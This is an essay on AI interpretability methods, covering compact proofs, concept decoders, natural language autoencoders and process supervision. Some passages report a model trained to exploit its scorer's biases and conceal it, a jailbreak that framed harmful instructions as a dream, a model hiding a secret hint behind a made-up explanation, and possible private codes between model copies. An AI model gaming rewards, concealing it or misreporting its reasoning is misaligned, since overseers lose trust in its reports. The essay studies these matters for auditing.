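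Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest. They measure the total length of the wiring and the component functions, plus a term for relating those functions to human concepts. Opening a box can greatly shorten the total. A single box containing the full table for parity on 112 variables needs about 5 × 10³³ bits. A chain of 111 boxes that each compute XOR needs about 1,800 bits, with 4 bits for the shared XOR table and 16 bits per box to specify its two input wires.

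A short description can still be hard to understand, and nobody knows how to calculate how hard it is to relate functions to human concepts. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression improves an explanation if the measure of length ranks models in the same order as how hard they are for people to understand. A researcher who relies on that condition assumes much of what they would want to establish.

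### Wholes that are more than sums

In *Aggregativity* (1997), the philosopher William Wimsatt asked when a property of a whole is merely the sum of its parts. He gave four conditions. First, rearranging the parts or swapping them for equivalent ones does not change the property. Second, adding or removing parts changes only its amount. Third, dividing the parts into groups and putting them back together does not change it. Fourth, the parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it. The mass of a pile of bricks meets all four conditions, but the strength of a brick bridge does not, because it depends on where the bricks go.

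Combiner B violates the last condition, since long residence helps some applicants and harms others. Wimsatt thought that scientists could still explain such properties by the parts, as long as they included how the parts are organised. We can explain B completely as a box that compares default with residence, wired to a box that checks income. But nobody could find this explanation by studying each variable alone and adding up the results.

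In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon described systems for which that shortcut almost works. In a nearly decomposable system, parts interact strongly within groups but only weakly between them. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. An engineer can study each room separately over short periods and represent it by its average temperature over long ones.

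Suppose the 112 bird attributes fell into 14 groups of eight, and each group affected the answer only through a single yes/no result. An auditor could check 14 tables of 256 rows and one table of 16,384 rows, or 19,968 rows in all, instead of 5 × 10³³.

But a trained network may not have such groups. Simon expected to find them in nature because complex systems form more easily from stable intermediate parts. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce one overall error, and it doesn't require any part to work on its own. OpenAI's sparse networks show that designers can impose a simpler structure, though this makes the networks somewhat less capable.

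Even in a system that engineers built from clear parts, those parts can be hard to find. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They could observe all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of about as many others had no effect. A few transistors were necessary for only one game. They performed simple operations, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter for that game, but a researcher might have named them "Donkey Kong transistors". The other methods also found patterns in the data without revealing how the chip processes information.

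This result is a reason to doubt that access to a network's weights is enough to understand it. It is a weaker objection to understanding by parts, because engineers understand the 6502 that way, as registers, adders and control circuits. Jonas and Kording had complete data about the transistors but lacked the right larger parts to group them into. People who study trained networks are in a worse position, because no engineer designed larger parts into the network and it may not have any.

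### When the translation does the work

Researchers who think they have found the right parts can test them by swapping activations between runs of the network. They propose an algorithm and look for the part of the network's activations that corresponds to one of the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on two inputs, replace that part in one run with its value from the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind such tests, partly to stop researchers from telling "just-so" stories unrelated to how a model works.

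A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply a reversible map that gathers it in one place. They usually restrict themselves to linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, given a few other assumptions:

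- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer can lead to every possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

They then trained such maps on real networks. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the order of the names. A powerful nonlinear map matched the language model to the algorithm perfectly on test sentences, even when the model had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model had finished training.

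Such maps succeed because they can compute the algorithm themselves. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently powerful map can calculate any variable from them. One analyst could then appear to confirm that combiner B's network compares default with residence before it uses income, and another that it looks up the applicant's row in a table. The leaking loan card had a similar problem, since its single line was easy to read only because the encoder had already computed the interaction.

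Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Requiring linear maps avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. A claim about a network's parts therefore needs a limit on how complex the map may be, and researchers have no agreed way to set one.

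### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggest that someone who understands a network should be able to prove facts about it without trying every input. This test is harder to pass with a convenient explanation.

They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. To find out how they worked, the researchers separated each network into paths. One path decides how much attention to pay to each number, and this attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by 1. Another path copies the number that receives the most attention. The researchers then wrote computer-assisted proofs that used more or less of this knowledge:

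| Knowledge used in the proof | Operations needed | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so it tries every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| The separation into paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| The paths and how they work | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the quantities that a proof has to treat as if they could take any value. For the proof that tries every input, these are the 64 output scores on each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ in all. Knowing the paths made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

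The shortest proof in the table guarantees only 70% accuracy for networks that are almost always right, because the researchers' account of the mechanism is inexact and a proof has to assume the worst about anything left unexplained. Small errors can also grow as they pass through a network. If each of ten successive components adds an error of size ε and doubles any error it receives, the final error can be as large as 1,023ε. Gauderis and colleagues hold that a person who can rebuild every component can recover the behaviour of the whole, but this may be far from true if each component is rebuilt only approximately.

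*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading explanations from any source, since an accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simple one gives a shorter proof. The same measure applies to opaque combiners. An auditor who knew only that a combiner was monotone could prove the income rule with a single query, so she understood something important about the combiner even if she could not follow the rest. But the networks in these experiments have so far been tiny. Gross and colleagues could feasibly try every input, as a comparison, only when the input had at most four numbers.

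### The case for studying the whole

Testing a whole system covers every route by which information reaches the output. If a concept score leaks information or a sparse autoencoder misses a concept, the effects can appear in the outputs even if nobody has identified their cause, but an explanation by parts would omit them.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that such explanations can succeed for large models. They compare AI systems to the weather and the brain, whose behaviour scientists cannot reduce to a few simple rules. A model can take up a terabyte, and they see little reason to expect anyone could compress it into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They recommend starting with patterns across the whole network and moving to smaller parts only when necessary.

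Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into a manageable number of smaller functions with only a few inputs each. The theorem does not answer this objection, because it does not guarantee that the smaller functions are readable. Every neural network already splits this way, into additions and multiplications, and its intermediate results usually mean nothing to anyone.

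Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right about complete explanations, but many questions can be answered with much less. An auditor who asks whether a default can ever help an applicant has to establish only that one fact, without compressing the whole model.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind took a similar approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks fully and towards problems where it could measure progress with a concrete task. It also advised researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought. Barez and colleagues call this approach "pragmatic" and contrast it with an "ambitious" one, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding.

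The pragmatic approach makes it easier to tell whether a method works, but success on a measurable task may not carry over to unmeasured cases. For example, Combiner B would do well on any set of tasks that left out row 8.

### An interpreter with a readable bottleneck

Instead of working out by hand how a network's activations lead to its behaviour, researchers can train another model to predict the behaviour from the activations. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta:

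1. An encoder reads the activations in one layer of Llama. For each token, it keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts.
2. A decoder, itself a modified copy of Llama, receives only those concepts and a question, and writes an answer.
3. To train both, the researchers take passages of 48 tokens from web pages. Llama reads the first 32, the encoder passes on concepts from the middle 16, and the decoder has to predict the last 16.
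4. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as their marital status.

The encoder never receives the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions. A separate procedure labels the concepts afterwards, as for a sparse autoencoder.

In one experiment, the researchers got Llama to give instructions for harmful acts by presenting them as part of a dream. When they asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about, its answers identified the harmful act in 50% of cases. None of the other methods, including asking Llama itself, reached 30%. In another experiment, they gave Llama a secret hint containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. Llama's explanations tended to cite a clever mathematical trick, while the decoder's answers revealed the hint more often. But the bottleneck,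 which limited the decoder to 16 concepts per token, sometimes removed useful information. On the most complicated trick for eliciting harmful instructions, the decoder identified the harmful act more than three times as often when it received the full activations.

This tool has the same structure as the systems it might help to explain. Its concepts are labelled and its answers depend on the activations only through those concepts, but nobody can follow how the decoder combines them. In one example, Llama assumed that a user was a man, and the labels of the relevant concepts described the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A reader can guess why those names would point to a man, but can't tell how the decoder would weigh them against a concept that pointed to a woman. There are about 8 × 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 16 concepts for a single token, so nobody could tabulate the decoder's answers. The concepts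 also have numerical strengths, which may carry more information than their labels.

The readable list still helps people check the decoder. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder attributed about half of the refusals to concern about legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. This is weak evidence for the decoder's explanation, because the same label also mentions full stops, which occur in almost any text.

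The explanation of an arithmetic mistake has better evidence. Llama often said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder's output mentioned dates in about 30% of these cases. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of them. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake, so an intervention, as well as the labels, supports the claim that date concepts contribute to it.

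Huang and colleagues argue that an assistant that succeeds at such tasks must have learned something true about the model's internal structure. They may be right, but the people who read the assistant's answers have not necessarily learned the same thing, because the assistant, though often right, is as opaque to them as the model it describes.

### Describing activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

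The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude, because without this step the verbalizer produced nonsense. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to its original style. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

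The descriptions were useful in audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that it had represented the user as Russian well before it answered. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another test, AI agents had to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model had learned to exploit the known biases of the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

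The sentences are readable variables, but the reconstructor that takes them as input is an opaque function, so the earlier questions about leakage apply here too. The copies could have developed a private code that used the choice or order of words to carry information people would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

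The descriptions often include invented details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text, although their general themes are more reliable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that the training checks only whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does. The words "row 8" have the same limitation. Anyone with the loan table can use them to look up the applicant's three answers, but they don't explain why combiner B refused her.

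Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answered this objection with an experiment. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then rebuilt the activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt activations to Claude's own changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but not that the activation is the plan or belief the description names.

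Others have objected that a verbalizer might rewrite nearby text without using the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on three models with different secret words. Given the same text, the same verbalizer produced a different answer for each model, which it could not have done from the text alone. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues found that the descriptions also reflect how activations combine. When they added and subtracted activations to form an analogy, the description mostly named the word that completed the analogy and rarely the word they had subtracted.

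There is less evidence that the descriptions help people predict what a model would do in other circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents that could also use activation-reading tools, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than agents that saw only the conversation. The descriptions usually mentioned both variables, the edited concept and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered, so readers were usually left to guess the function connecting them.

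Better reconstruction may not solve this. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reconstructing activations more accurately does not necessarily reconstruct behaviour more accurately. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that reconstruction kept improving during training while the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or how a model had solved a mathematics problem. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

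The same study provides good evidence that the method can reveal information a model cannot report. Qwen3-8B, an open model, usually identified a writer's native language or age group better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This advantage may not last, since the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone.

It is also unclear how much an interpreter gains from training. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, gave an AI agent a searchable collection of 26 million activations, the texts they came from, and simple tools for adding and subtracting activations. Without any training of its own, this system found more of the main concepts in a passage than either a sparse autoencoder or a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They did not test natural language autoencoders. An advantage of their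 system is that people can read the texts it retrieved and repeat its calculations.

### Building systems from small readable steps

All these methods try to explain a system after training. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought proposed building systems from the start out of steps that people can understand and supervise. They compare such a system to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work before launch because they understood its modules and the plan for combining them. Outcome supervision instead trains a system as a whole and rewards it for good final results.

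A bank could split its loan decision into steps that check whether income is steady, compare the applicant's other answers and combine the results. If it tried to build combiner B this way, a reviewer would have to approve a step that checks whether the answers on default and long residence match, and she would probably want to know why that mattered.

In process supervision, reviewers judge each step only by its inputs and outputs, so nobody has to understand how it works inside. A language model may carry out every step, so each one is a small opaque function that combines its inputs. If a step takes three yes/no answers, a reviewer can try all eight cases, but if it summarises a medical history, she can check only a sample. The method assumes that she can recognise a good summary and notice when one omits something important.

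Understanding a model by parts also assumes that the output of each step means what it appears to mean. If training rewards the steps for the success of the final answer, one step may learn to pass hidden information to the next, as in a jointly trained bottleneck model. Rewarding each step only for its own quality removes much of the incentive to do this, though it probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

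Errors can also add up. If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and each is right 99% of the time, the task succeeds only about 37% of the time. Reviewers can reduce the risk of failure by checking results along the way, but only if a mistake is visible at the step where it occurs.

Finally, somebody has to review both the individual steps and the plan that determines which step runs when. Both rules in the loan memory looked acceptable alone, but together with a selector they reproduced combiner B. If a neural network produces the plan, that network is an opaque combiner too.
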